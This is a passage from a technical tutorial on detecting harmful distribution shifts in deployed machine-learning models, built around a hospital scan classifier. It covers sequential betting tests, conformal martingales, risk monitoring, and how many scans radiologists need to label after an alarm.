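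Their own method uses records of how the pipeline processed each case, such as whether two tables matched, how old the data were and which software version ran.

1. Use these records to identify faults in the new data.
2. Reproduce the faults in the old labelled data. If matching failed for half of the new customers, for example, treat it as having failed for a random half of the old ones.
3. Reweight the old customers so that they resemble the new ones on the variables that the faults did not affect.
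4. Run the model on the altered old data and compare its predictions with the known labels. The result is an estimate of its current performance.
5. Repeat the calculation with one fault repaired. The difference estimates how much that repair would help.

The tests are "counterfactual" because they estimate how well the model would have done on the old customers under the new conditions.

Leest and colleagues evaluated the method on twelve public datasets with natural differences between groups, such as people in different regions, and on three datasets collected over time. They added simulated faults to all fifteen. The next table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

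| | Twelve datasets | Streaming customers |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Faults and population together | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Reproducing both causes gave the best estimates in most of the comparisons. But when data were missing, assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of the F1 score of a model that predicts loan defaults. An average error of 1.7 points is nearly as large as the 2-point rise the hospital would tolerate in the earlier power analysis, so an estimate like this could easily be wrong about whether a shift exceeds that tolerance.

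A twelve-week simulation with the streaming data shows that the size of a shift may be a poor guide to its harm. In week 6, matching failed for a substantial share of customers, but fixing it would have helped little. A change in how the software recorded payment methods did more damage. In week 12, restoring up-to-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the customers who cancelled.

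The method assumes that the pipeline records show the faults that matter, and that customers who are alike on the unaffected variables have the same distribution of outcomes and other features as before. In the main experiments, the researchers specified which faults were present. When they introduced four faults at once and specified only some of them, the estimates were less accurate.

The second assumption may have failed in week 8 of the simulation. The model's performance dropped sharply even without the simulated faults, while the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled within a week. The method's estimate did not show the drop, and the cause is still unknown. Labels revealed the drop, but in this simulation they took 37 days to arrive.

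## How can the test run continuously without constant false alarms?

If labels arrive weeks late, a hospital will want to test its new scans every day rather than once. An ordinary significance test limits the chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. With independent daily tests at the 5% level and no shift, that chance reaches $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%, after 30 days. Over a year, the hospital should expect about 18 false alarms.

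The tests won't be independent, because they all use the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain unusually few bright scans, the hospital may get false alarms day after day. The expected number of false alarms is still 18 a year, but they come in clusters, which makes them look more like a real shift.

Repeating the test on a growing pool of all the new scans doesn't solve the problem either. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated this with streams of 1,000 yes-or-no values. As each stream grew, they recomputed an ordinary lower confidence bound on the average, which should be above the true average at most 10% of the time. The bound met that limit at any single sample size, but the share of streams in which it had been too high at least once soon exceeded 10%. If the streams never ended,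 the bound would eventually be too high in every one of them.

### Bonferroni over an unlimited future

For 30 planned tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. A hospital that plans to monitor its classifier indefinitely has no fixed number of tests to divide by. It can instead give later tests smaller shares of the 5%, as long as the shares total no more than 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider two ways to do this. If each threshold is half the previous one, the 30th is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. If the thresholds fall as $1/i^2$, the 30th is about 0.00003 and the 365th is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A permutation test would need more than four million shuffles to produce a p-value as small as the 365th threshold.

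Either way, a shift in the second year is much harder to detect than the same shift in the first week. In the simulations, the halving rule was so strict that the confidence bound stopped tightening, even though each look added 25 new observations. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary here because it doesn't account for the fact that tests on a growing pool mostly repeat each other.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help if the individual tests are invalid. Suppose the hospital sees patients with symptoms on Mondays and does routine screening on other days. Monday's scans will differ from a reference sample that covers the whole week, so a daily test will tend to reject every Monday. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches of a reasonable size. Shuffling a whole week's scans removes the weekly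 cycle, but the hospital then has to wait for the week to end before testing. For a seasonal cycle, the reference sample should cover a full year, or the analyst should compare January with January.

### Testing by betting

A *sequential test* lets the analyst look at the data as often as they like. One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis.

In the earlier chi-squared example, the classifier labelled 20% of the first hospital's scans *malignant*. Assume for now that the analyst knows this share exactly. The analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets all of it on each new scan. If the classifier labels the scan *malignant*, the money grows by a factor of 1.5, and otherwise it shrinks by a factor of 0.875. If the share is still 20%, the average factor is

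$$0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.875 = 1$$

so the analyst cannot expect to gain. If the share has risen to 30%, the money tends to grow. Here is a possible first week with ten scans a day.

| Day | *Malignant* predictions out of 10 | Money at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.01 |
| 6 | 3 | 9.29 |
| 7 | 4 | 21.1 |

The analyst raises an alarm when the money reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. This happens on day 7.

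*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, guarantees that under the null hypothesis the money has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20. Suppose the analyst always stops betting once the money reaches 20. If the money reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average final amount would be more than $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, the starting amount. But nobody can make an average profit from bets that are fair or worse, whatever rule they use for stopping. The analyst can therefore check the money after every scan, and continue after a disappointing week, without further correction. The one strict requirement is to fix each bet before seeing its outcome.

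The factors 1.5 (0.3/0.2) and 0.875 (0.7/0.8) are each outcome's probability under a 30% share divided by its probability under a 20% share. These factors make the money grow fastest if the true share is 30%. The logarithm of the money then rises by an average of 0.028 per scan, so an alarm takes about $\ln(20)/0.028$, or 106 scans. A one-off test needs about the same number for 80% power, so continuous checking requires few extra scans if the analyst has guessed the right shift.

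If the share instead falls to 10%, the analyst loses money and will probably never raise an alarm. To guard against this, the analyst can bet half the starting money on a rise and half on a fall. The money bet on a rise then has to double once more, which takes about 25 more scans.

The same calculation shows how false alarms trade off against *detection delay*, the number of scans between the shift and the alarm. The table gives approximate average delays for a shift present from the start, with the best bet for each share.

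| New share of *malignant* predictions | $\alpha$ = 5% | $\alpha$ = 1% | $\alpha$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 106 | 163 | 245 |
| 25% | 406 | 624 | 936 |

Making false alarms 50 times less likely only slightly more than doubles the delay, but halving the size of the shift nearly quadruples it.

### Never a false alarm, or rarely one

These delays assume that the shift is present from the first day. While the share stays at 20%, repeatedly multiplying the analyst's money by the result of a fair bet shrinks it in a typical run, although a few very lucky runs keep the average at 1. After 1,000 scans without a shift, the money is typically around $10^{-11}$. If the share then rises to 30%, the analyst must first win back those losses, so the alarm takes about 1,020 more scans instead of 106.

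Two older procedures avoid this by starting a new bet after every observation. If $S_n$ is the money after $n$ observations, someone who had started with one unit after observation $i$ would now have $S_n/S_i$. The *CUSUM* procedure raises an alarm when the largest of these amounts reaches a threshold $c$, and the *Shiryaev-Roberts* procedure does so when their sum does:

$$\max_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \ge c \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \ge c$$

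Old losses no longer delay the alarm. But because new bets keep starting, one will eventually win enough by chance to trigger a false alarm, so these procedures can't keep the chance of ever raising one low. Instead, they guarantee that, without a shift, the *average* number of observations before an alarm is at least $c$.

That is a much weaker guarantee about any particular month. Vovk and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with $c$ set to one million and no shift. The average time to a false alarm was 1.125 million observations, but half the alarms came before 0.78 million and a quarter before 0.32 million. If a hospital's false alarms followed the same pattern and the average time to one was a year, the hospital would have about a one-in-four chance of a false alarm in the first three and a half months.

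A hospital that would shut down the classifier after an alarm may prefer a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If an alarm only means that a radiologist labels some more scans, an occasional false alarm is tolerable, and a procedure that doesn't become slower to detect shifts the longer it runs is probably better.

### Conformal test martingales

The bet on *malignant* predictions required the analyst to know the old share exactly. The classical *CUSUM* and Shiryaev-Roberts methods require even more. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that they make very strong assumptions about the distributions before and after the change.

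*Conformal test martingales* avoid constant false alarms by betting on ranks. A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. *Retrain or not retrain* uses the following version.

1. Give each case a score that measures how typical or unusual it is. The score might be the distance from a scan to the most similar scan in the training data, or the difference between the correct answer and the model's prediction.
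2. Compute the new case's p-value, which is its rank among all the scores so far divided by their number, with ties broken at random. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the money by $1 + \epsilon(p - 0.5)$. With $\epsilon = -1$ this is a bet on small p-values, with $\epsilon = 1$ a bet on large ones, and with $\epsilon = 0$ no bet. For uniform p-values, the average factor is 1.
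4. Divide the starting money equally among the three values of $\epsilon$, and redistribute 1% of it after every step, so that some money is always available for a new direction.

The null hypothesis is that the whole stream, including the reference cases, is exchangeable. If an alarm is raised when a test martingale reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Vovk and colleagues recommend splitting the training data into three parts, running a martingale for each, and retraining when two of the three reach 100. Without a shift, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1.5%. They add the CUSUM or Shiryaev-Roberts procedure to detect later shifts.

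The choice of score determines whether the method needs labels. In one experiment, models learned to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then the stream switched to red wines. The test detected the switch after a median of 29 red wines when the score used distances between wines, which requires no ratings. The median was 55 when the score used a neural network's errors, and 88 when it used the size of those errors but not their direction. With another kind of model, the score based on error size took 720 red wines.

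The fastest alarm came from the distance-based score, which contains no information about the model's errors. The models did predict red wines worse, but this score could have raised the alarm just as quickly if they had not. Podkopaev and Ramdas object more generally that conformal martingales detect departures from exchangeability, which need not be harmful. The guarantee limits false alarms over time, but it doesn't limit alarms from benign shifts, which made up most of the total in the earlier example of weekly tests.

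### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) broadens the null hypothesis to try to avoid alarms for mild covariate shift. The broader null allows the input distribution to change, as long as the probability of each label given the input stays the same and the system has correctly estimated how the inputs changed.

WATCH runs two martingales. The main martingale uses the model's errors, so it needs labels. The companion martingale uses only the inputs, and when it reaches a set threshold, the main martingale starts to adapt. A domain classifier provides importance weights for the reference cases, and the main martingale compares the new case's score with the reweighted scores.

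| Companion (inputs only) | Main martingale (labelled cases) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, so no alarm |
| High | High | Covariate shift too severe for reweighting |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

In an experiment with survey data on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of respondents after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals were supposed to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. They still met this target after the change, but a standard conformal martingale raised an alarm. WATCH adapted by narrowing the intervals and raised no alarm.

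WATCH took an average of 116 cases to raise an alarm on a concept shift in the same data, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the model's errors took 537 at the same 1% false-alarm level. WATCH may be faster partly because it tests a less specific claim. It bets on both unusually high and unusually low errors, so it can also raise an alarm when a model becomes more accurate.

Ville's inequality bounds the chance that WATCH ever raises a false alarm, as it does for other conformal martingales. The paper's main theorem holds only if each new case does not depend on the order of earlier cases, though it may depend on their values. Early versions of the paper omitted this assumption, and Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem after finding a counterexample with only three observations. The assumption holds for the null hypothesis that WATCH uses, so the correction does not affect the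 experiments.

"Mild" has a narrower meaning here than "benign" in the hospital example. At the third hospital, where the share of scans showing dense tissue rose from 50% to 80%, the cancer classifier's error rate rose from 10% to 13.6%. This is pure covariate shift, and the first hospital has plenty of dense scans to reweight. If WATCH estimates the weights correctly, its null hypothesis is true, so it should not raise an alarm. It can keep its prediction sets valid by listing both diagnoses more often, but the classifier still makes the extra mistakes, so a hospital that defines its tolerance by the error rate has to test that rate.

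### Tracking the model's errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas change the null hypothesis from "the distributions are equal" to "the model's risk has not risen by more than a tolerance". *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the model's current risk rather than its average since deployment. Two other methods are designed to reduce the need for labels. One is from *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, and the other is PPRM, from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). All four methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but under different assumptions.

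| Method | Null hypothesis | Labels needed in deployment | Main assumption behind the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Average risk since deployment never exceeds the old risk plus a tolerance | Yes, but they may arrive late | Independent cases |
| Timans and colleagues | Risk at every step, given the past, is at most a fixed limit | One at every step | Bounded loss only |
| *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* | Average share of high-error cases never exceeds the old share plus a tolerance | None | Wrongly flagged cases don't become more common |
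| Zhang and colleagues | Same as Podkopaev and Ramdas | A few at every step | Labelled cases are a random sample |

Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence bound on the old risk from held-out labelled cases. They compute a lower bound on the new risk from a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with, say, 95% probability. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new risk exceeds the upper bound on the old risk plus the tolerance. This works for any kind of shift, including concept shift.

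One experiment used distorted images of handwritten digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points of added risk. Over 50 runs with batches of 50 images, only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it arguably looks like the mildest distortion to a human. Another experiment used small photographs with three strengths of fog, and only the thickest fog consistently raised the risk by more than 5 points. A sensitive test for any difference in the images could have raised an alarm for the weaker fog too.

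Running the test continuously without constant false alarms requires a large margin. In one simulation, 1,000 held-out cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. If a hospital had the same margin, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 2 points, it would get an alarm only after the test showed that the new error rate exceeded 14.5%, so a rise to 14% would probably never trigger one.

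Averaging over the whole time since deployment also makes late changes slower to detect. Suppose the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 scans and then jumps to 20%. The average passes 12% only after another 250 scans, or another 2,500 if the jump comes after 10,000 scans. Until the average passes 12%, the null hypothesis is still true, so an alarm would count as false.

Timans and colleagues avoid this problem in the null hypothesis itself by asking whether the risk exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$ at any step. Their test is a bet on the losses $z_i$:

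$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \big(1 + \lambda_i(z_i - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier losses and grows when they have been high. The bet on *malignant* predictions has the same form, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\lambda = 0.625$ and $z_i = 1$ for each *malignant* prediction. Evidence of good performance before the shift still delays the alarm, so later shifts take longer to detect. If the test uses only a window of recent losses, it reacts faster but false alarms become more likely.

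One experiment with the method used satellite images that show how buildings and land use changed over 16 years. A model trained on the first 11 years listed possible categories for each image from the last five. At most 10% of the lists were allowed to omit the correct category. The share that omitted it fell slightly in the second of those five years, then rose sharply. Of the tests that control false alarms, the betting test had the shortest delays. A simple check of the average loss so far, which doesn't guarantee control of false alarms here, raised some of its alarms too early.

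These two methods suit applications where the correct answer is soon known. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls the lack of labels at detection time a major restriction on many early detectors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* uses the error-predicting model described earlier in place of labels. Using old labelled data, the analyst chooses a cutoff above which a predicted error usually means a high actual error. In deployment, the analyst measures the share of new inputs whose predicted error exceeds the cutoff, then subtracts the rate of mistaken flags in the old data.

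The method was tested on US census data from different states and years, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The shifts began at step 3,300, and the average alarm came at step 3,727. Averaging the predicted errors without a cutoff detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

The guarantee fails if inputs the model handles well start to exceed the cutoff more often, which could happen if a new scanner makes easy scans look difficult. Nobody can rule that out without labels. The method also has no power against a pure concept shift, as in the example of two worlds with the same scans.

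PPRM combines a few real labels with many artificial ones from another model. Suppose the artificial labels imply that the monitored model has an error rate of 8% on the unlabelled scans. On a random sample that radiologists have labelled, the true error rate is 12%, but the artificial labels imply 9%. They understate the rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 11%. Poor artificial labels make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, so the guarantee holds whatever their quality. However, the labelled scans must be a random sample, so the correction will be wrong if radiologists label only the scans that worry them.

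Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to small photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The average risk passed its limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 using the real labels alone, and a method without labels raised none during the experiment. In a similar test on a language model that answers questions, PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 using the real labels alone. These improvements are modest, and the experiments allowed a fairly high false-alarm probability, 25% unless stated otherwise. The delay also depends on how many labels the hospital can obtain per day.

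### Confirming a correction

Sometimes the hospital already has a good idea of what changed. Suppose it adopts a classifier from a place where 46% of masses were malignant, and its own records suggest a rate of only 26%. It could correct the classifier's probabilities under the label-shift assumption, then use new diagnoses to check whether the correction helps.

*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) turns this check into a bet. For each new case, the analyst multiplies the money by the corrected model's probability for the actual diagnosis, divided by the original model's probability for it. For example, a mass with a 50% probability of being malignant under the original model has a probability of about 29% under the corrected one. The factor is then 0.71/0.50, or 1.42, if the mass is benign, and 0.29/0.50, or 0.58, if it is malignant. Under the null hypothesis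 that the original probabilities are right, the factor averages 1, so Ville's inequality again limits the chance of ever wrongly confirming the correction.

The analyst must choose the correction before seeing the diagnoses used to test it. The expected number of labelled cases needed is about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average growth per case in the logarithm of the money. The analyst can estimate this growth in advance if the correction is right.

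A confirmation shows that the corrected model predicts better than the original. It does not show that 26% is the right figure, since a correction to 30% might have passed too. It also may not show that a shift occurred, because an original model with badly calibrated probabilities could predict worse than the corrected one without any shift. Choi therefore recommends other methods for estimating the size of a shift.

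### References that follow the drift

A hospital may want to update its reference sample regularly, so that ordinary changes don't keep raising alarms. If it updates the sample too often, it can miss a slow shift completely.

Suppose the share of *malignant* predictions rises by half a percentage point every month, from 20% to 32% over two years. Each month, the analyst compares 1,000 new scans with 1,000 from the month before. A two-sided test at the 5% level has only about a 6% chance of detecting such a small change. Over the two years, the hospital should expect about 1.4 alarms, compared with 1.2 if nothing had changed. Comparing the last month with the first would almost certainly detect the 12-point rise.

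The same thing can happen without anyone deciding to update the reference. The conformal p-values in *Retrain or not retrain* rank each new case among all earlier cases, including those from after the shift. In one of the wine experiments, a martingale grew after the switch to red wine but stopped growing about 900 wines later. By then, so many of the earlier wines were red that red wine had become what Vovk and colleagues call a "new normal". WATCH stops adding new cases to its reference sample once it begins to adapt, but it keeps updating its weights, so slow covariate shift may still never trigger its main alarm.

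The hospital can keep the original reference sample permanently and test new scans against both it and a more recent reference, giving each test half the permitted false-alarm probability. Before new scans join the recent reference, radiologists should label a random sample of them and check the classifier's error rate. Otherwise, scans from a period when the classifier was already doing badly could become the standard for judging later ones.

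## After an alarm, what should the human label, and how much?

After an alarm, new labels can show whether the classifier makes more mistakes than before, and they can also help train a better one. To measure the error rate, the radiologists have to label a random sample of the new scans. For retraining, the hospital may prefer a *targeted* sample of scans that look unfamiliar or difficult, but the share of mistakes in that sample is a biased estimate of the overall error rate.

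### The size of a random audit

Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 10% and wants to know whether the rate has risen to 15%. The radiologists label $n$ randomly chosen new scans and count the classifier's mistakes. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power,

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90} + 0.84\sqrt{0.15 \times 0.85}}{0.15 - 0.10}\right)^2 \approx 250$$

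The hospital concludes that the error rate is above 10% if the classifier got more than about 13% of these scans (33 out of 250) wrong. The number of labels the hospital needs depends heavily on how small a rise it wants to detect.

| True error rate | Random labels needed to show that it is above 10% |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1,470 |
| 14% | 390 |
| 15% | 250 |
| 20% | 70 |

The audit only counts right and wrong answers, so the number of pixels in a scan doesn't matter. The audit can also detect a pure concept shift, which no test on the scans alone can do.

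As with any non-significant test, an audit that doesn't reject its null hypothesis doesn't establish that the hypothesis is true. If the radiologists find 25 mistakes in 250 scans, the measured error rate is 10%, but the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 13%. If the true rate is 10%, a hospital needs about 1,550 labels for an 80% chance of showing, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 12%.

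### What to label for retraining

Suppose a detector flags 200 of 1,000 new scans as unfamiliar. The classifier misclassifies 30% of the flagged scans and 5% of the others, so its overall error rate is 10%. If radiologists label only the flagged scans, they will measure an error rate of about 30%.

The hospital can correct this bias if every scan had a known chance of selection. Suppose the radiologists label 100 of the 200 flagged scans and find 30 mistakes, and label 80 of the 800 others and find 4. The raw rate is 34 out of 180, or 19%. But each flagged scan had a one-in-two chance of selection and each of the others had one in ten, so each mistake counts as two in the first group and ten in the second. That gives 30 × 2 + 4 × 10 = 100 mistakes in 1,000 scans, which is the correct 10%. If the radiologists label none of the unflagged scans, no weighting can fix the estimate.

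Targeted labels may not be the best ones for retraining. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, studied a classifier that identifies 21 types of smart-home device from their network traffic. They trained it on data from late 2021, then retrained it every week for two years on newly labelled traffic. Labelling everything kept it accurate but required about 33,000 labels a week. The table shows the results with fewer labels.

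| Traffic records labelled each week | Share labelled | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Those that a drift detector flagged | 2.66% | 0.917 |
| A random sample, at the rate the detector flagged | 10.15% | 0.965 |
| A random sample at a fixed rate | 0.1% | 0.897 |
| Those on which the classifier was least confident | 0.1% | 0.885 |
| A random sample, with more labels when the detector flagged more | 0.083% | 0.893 |
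| A random sample, at a rate chosen by chance | 0.050% | 0.880 |

The detector flagged records from only some of the new patterns in the traffic, while random samples covered those patterns more evenly. In one week in mid-2022, the F1 score for a smart speaker fell from 0.938 to 0.446, and after retraining on flagged records it was 0.389 the following week.

The first two rows exaggerate the advantage of random sampling because the random samples contained almost four times as many labels. (The detector also learned from the new labels, and when it learned only from records it had flagged, it flagged fewer and fewer.) In the third and fourth rows, where the number of labels was equal, random sampling did better than choosing the least confident cases by about 0.012.

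Azizi and colleagues conclude that it is best to use a drift detector to decide how many records to label, then choose those records at random. Their evidence for using the detector this way is weak. A straight line between the random-sampling results at 0.050% and 0.1% gives an F1 score of about 0.891 at 0.083%, and letting the detector set the rate gave 0.893. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

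Targeted labelling still makes sense when the hospital knows what is missing from its training data. If 2% of the new scans show breast implants, a random sample of 250 will include about five, too few to teach the classifier much. The hospital should label extra scans with implants and leave those extra scans out of its estimate of the error rate.

### A two-stage protocol

The input test and the labels can be combined as follows.

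1. **Input alarm.** A test on unlabelled scans rejects. Before anyone labels a scan, staff check whether a software fault explains the change.
2. **Small random audit.** The radiologists label a fixed number of randomly chosen recent scans, such as 250, without seeing the classifier's answers.
3. **Decision.** If there are more than about 33 mistakes, the hospital treats the shift as harmful. If there are clearly fewer, it keeps the classifier. If the result is close, it can label more scans, but it should plan for this by using a sequential test from the start.
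4. **Targeted labelling.** If the shift is harmful, the radiologists look at the mistakes from the audit and label more scans of the kinds the classifier gets wrong, along with some random ones.
5. **Retraining.** The hospital trains a new classifier and compares it with the old one on fresh random scans that neither has trained on.
6. **New reference sample.** The hospital sets aside recent scans as the reference for future tests. It needs new reference outputs too if the test uses the classifier's outputs, since retraining changes them.

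In the earlier invented example, only 9 of the 39 alarms in a hundred weeks concerned a harmful shift. Suppose the model's error rate is 15% in weeks with a harmful shift and 10% in other weeks. A 250-label audit after each alarm would confirm about 7.2 of the 9 harmful shifts and wrongly confirm 1.5 of the other 30 alarms. Harmful shifts would then account for 83% of confirmed alarms, compared with 23% of all alarms.

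While the radiologists work on the audit, the hospital can leave the classifier running as usual, have a radiologist check every answer, let the classifier abstain on unfamiliar scans, or turn it off. If the hospital takes 100 scans a day and the radiologists label 25 of them, the audit lasts ten days. If the shift has raised the error rate from 10% to 15%, the classifier will make 50 additional mistakes in that time. Only 23% of alarms concern a harmful shift, so the average is about 12 additional mistakes per alarm. That might be acceptable if the classifier only decides which scans the radiologists read first. If nobody reviews the scans it calls benign, the hospital should have a radiologist read them until the audit is finished.

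### Systems that check alarms with labels

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) describes an early version of this protocol. Its first test uses no labels. Depending on the variant, it either monitors how uncertain the classifier is or runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each input feature. After an alarm, the system requests labels for the inputs around the suspected change and uses them in a second test.

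In the version that monitors uncertainty, the second test trains a classifier on the labelled cases from before the suspected change and measures its error on those from after it, then does the same in reverse. If either error is much higher than it is after shuffling the two groups together, the system confirms the change and retrains. The test needs twice as many labels per alarm as the original training set contained, far more than a simple audit needs. It also checks whether the data have changed rather than whether the deployed classifier has become worse.

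The table shows the results for this version on three real data streams.

| Data | Changes found | Labels used | Accuracy | Best accuracy of a detector that used every label | Accuracy without updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages | 100% | 31% | 85% | 84% | 57% |
| Keystrokes | 14% | 14% | 88% | 86% | 56% |
| Body posture | 100% | 15% | 56% | 56% | 46% |

The version that tests each feature saved labels less reliably. It used between 34% and 98% of the labels on seven simulated datasets. On the newsgroup messages it never raised an alarm, so it requested no labels and accuracy stayed at 57%. In an eighth simulated dataset, only the relation between inputs and labels changed, and both versions detected nothing and requested no labels. The second test can remove false alarms, but it can't detect a shift that the first test missed.

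In *MLDemon*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) keep a running estimate of a model's performance by combining unlabelled data with a small number of expert labels. Their system also determines when to collect more labels, within a budget. They report that it did better than existing methods on data with several kinds of drift, and prove that its error shrinks at the best possible rate for a broad class of drifts.

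*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) presents Drift2Act, which also chooses what to do after an audit. It computes the average loss on the labelled inputs, then picks the most useful action that its remaining budget allows, with a compulsory pause between costly interventions. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, explains that Drift2Act sizes its random audits according to the evidence of drift and uses an upper limit on the model's risk to decide between the model's predictions and a fallback. Cao notes that a loose limit can trigger the fallback even when the risk is acceptable. For instance, a classifier that made 25 mistakes on 250 labelled inputs would have a measured error rate of 10%, but a hospital that required an upper limit below 12% would stop using it.

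Another system, PORTAL (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*), helps with the comparison between old and new models in step 5. It starts with several candidate ways of making predictions, such as the original network and a version that has adjusted itself to the new images. For each batch, PORTAL requests a few labels and picks one candidate. Each label tests every candidate, but only images on which the candidates disagree can show which is better. PORTAL stops requesting labels when the remaining ones could not change the choice, or when the possible gain in accuracy is too small to justify another label.

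On two collections of distorted photographs, PORTAL used 91.3% and 94.6% fewer labels than a method that always labelled the images with the largest disagreements, and was about as accurate. But always applying one particular adjustment gave slightly higher accuracy than PORTAL on both collections and needed no labels. The labels were more useful when this adjustment was harmful. On a stream of pictures sorted by class, it lowered accuracy from 50.88% to 22.58%, while PORTAL reached 51.28%.

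The same paper shows that when the choice of scans to label is biased, more labels can make the wrong decision more likely. Suppose the retrained classifier is 2 percentage points more accurate than the old one, but the radiologists label the kinds of scan on which it does relatively badly, so it looks 1 point less accurate. If the two classifiers disagree on about 16% of scans, the chance of keeping the old classifier is about 60% with 100 labels, 79% with 1,000 and 99% with 10,000.

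### Should inputs or past labels trigger more labelling?

A hospital that continually labels a few scans can decide to label more when it detects changes in the scans, or when it finds that the model made mistakes on those already labelled. Cao compares these two approaches mathematically and in experiments.

In Cao's setup, a monitor sees every input but must request a label to learn whether the model got it right. The model's risk is at most $\tau$ until a change raises it to $r$. Before the change, the monitor may request labels for an average share $b$ of the inputs. The chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ inputs must be at most $m/A$, so a larger $A$ means a stricter limit on false alarms. Only labels can raise the alarm, though the inputs can lead the monitor to request more labels.

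The amount of evidence in each label depends on

$$h(r) = r\ln\frac{r}{\tau} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}$$

Even a monitor that gets a label for every input needs about $\ln A / h(r)$ inputs to raise an alarm, where $h(r)$ is the average growth per observation in the logarithm of the money from the best possible bet. In the earlier example with *malignant* predictions, $h(r)$ was 0.028.

Cao considers label budgets of the form $b = c/\ln A$, where $c$ is a constant, and proves that any rule that decides when to label from past labels alone has a worst-case delay of at least about

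$$\left(\frac{1}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{c}\right)\ln A = \frac{\ln A}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{b}$$

The first term is the time needed to collect evidence, and the second is the wait for the next label. If the monitor labels one input in a hundred, a change just after a label can go undetected for about a hundred inputs, because the monitor gets no new evidence in between. With $\tau$ at 10%, $r$ at 15% and $A$ at a million, collecting the evidence takes about 1,130 inputs. The wait adds 100 inputs if $b$ is 1%, and 1,000 if $b$ is 0.1%.

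A monitor that tracks the inputs can avoid this wait if the harmful change also shifts them. Cao proves this for inputs with a Gaussian distribution whose mean moves by a fixed amount. If the inputs don't change, the lower bound applies to every monitor.

The proof needs the limit on *early* false alarms to rule out monitors like the following. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm immediately with probability $1-b$, and otherwise labels everything and applies a very strict test. Its average label use is within the budget, and the rare strict runs make its average time to a false alarm long. If it is still running when a change happens, it also detects the change after a short delay. But nobody would want to use it, because it usually raises a false alarm at the start.

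Cao tested the rules on 2018 US census data, using a model trained on California data to predict people's incomes. The average inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. Yet the model's error rate fell from 17.1% in California to 14.9% in DC, and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. The tolerance was about 20.1%, so only the South Dakota shift was harmful.

The input trigger compares blocks of about 340 to 400 people with the California data, and labels everyone in the next block if the difference is large. The rule based on past labels alternates between labelling everyone and pausing when recent results look good. In a further experiment, the inputs stayed the same, but each of the model's results had a 15% chance of being switched between right and wrong, which raised its error rate to 27.0%. The table shows the average number of people between the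 change and the alarm, for two label budgets and with $A$ set to one million. Each run stopped after 200,000 people, so the largest figures understate the delay.

| What determines the labelling | South Dakota, 1% budget | South Dakota, 0.2% budget | Only labels change, 1% budget | Only labels change, 0.2% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,156 | 1,293 | 136,060 | 193,622 |
| Past labels | 4,260 | 16,706 | 4,906 | 18,957 |
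| Either, with the budget split equally | 1,150 | 1,300 | 9,614 | 41,934 |
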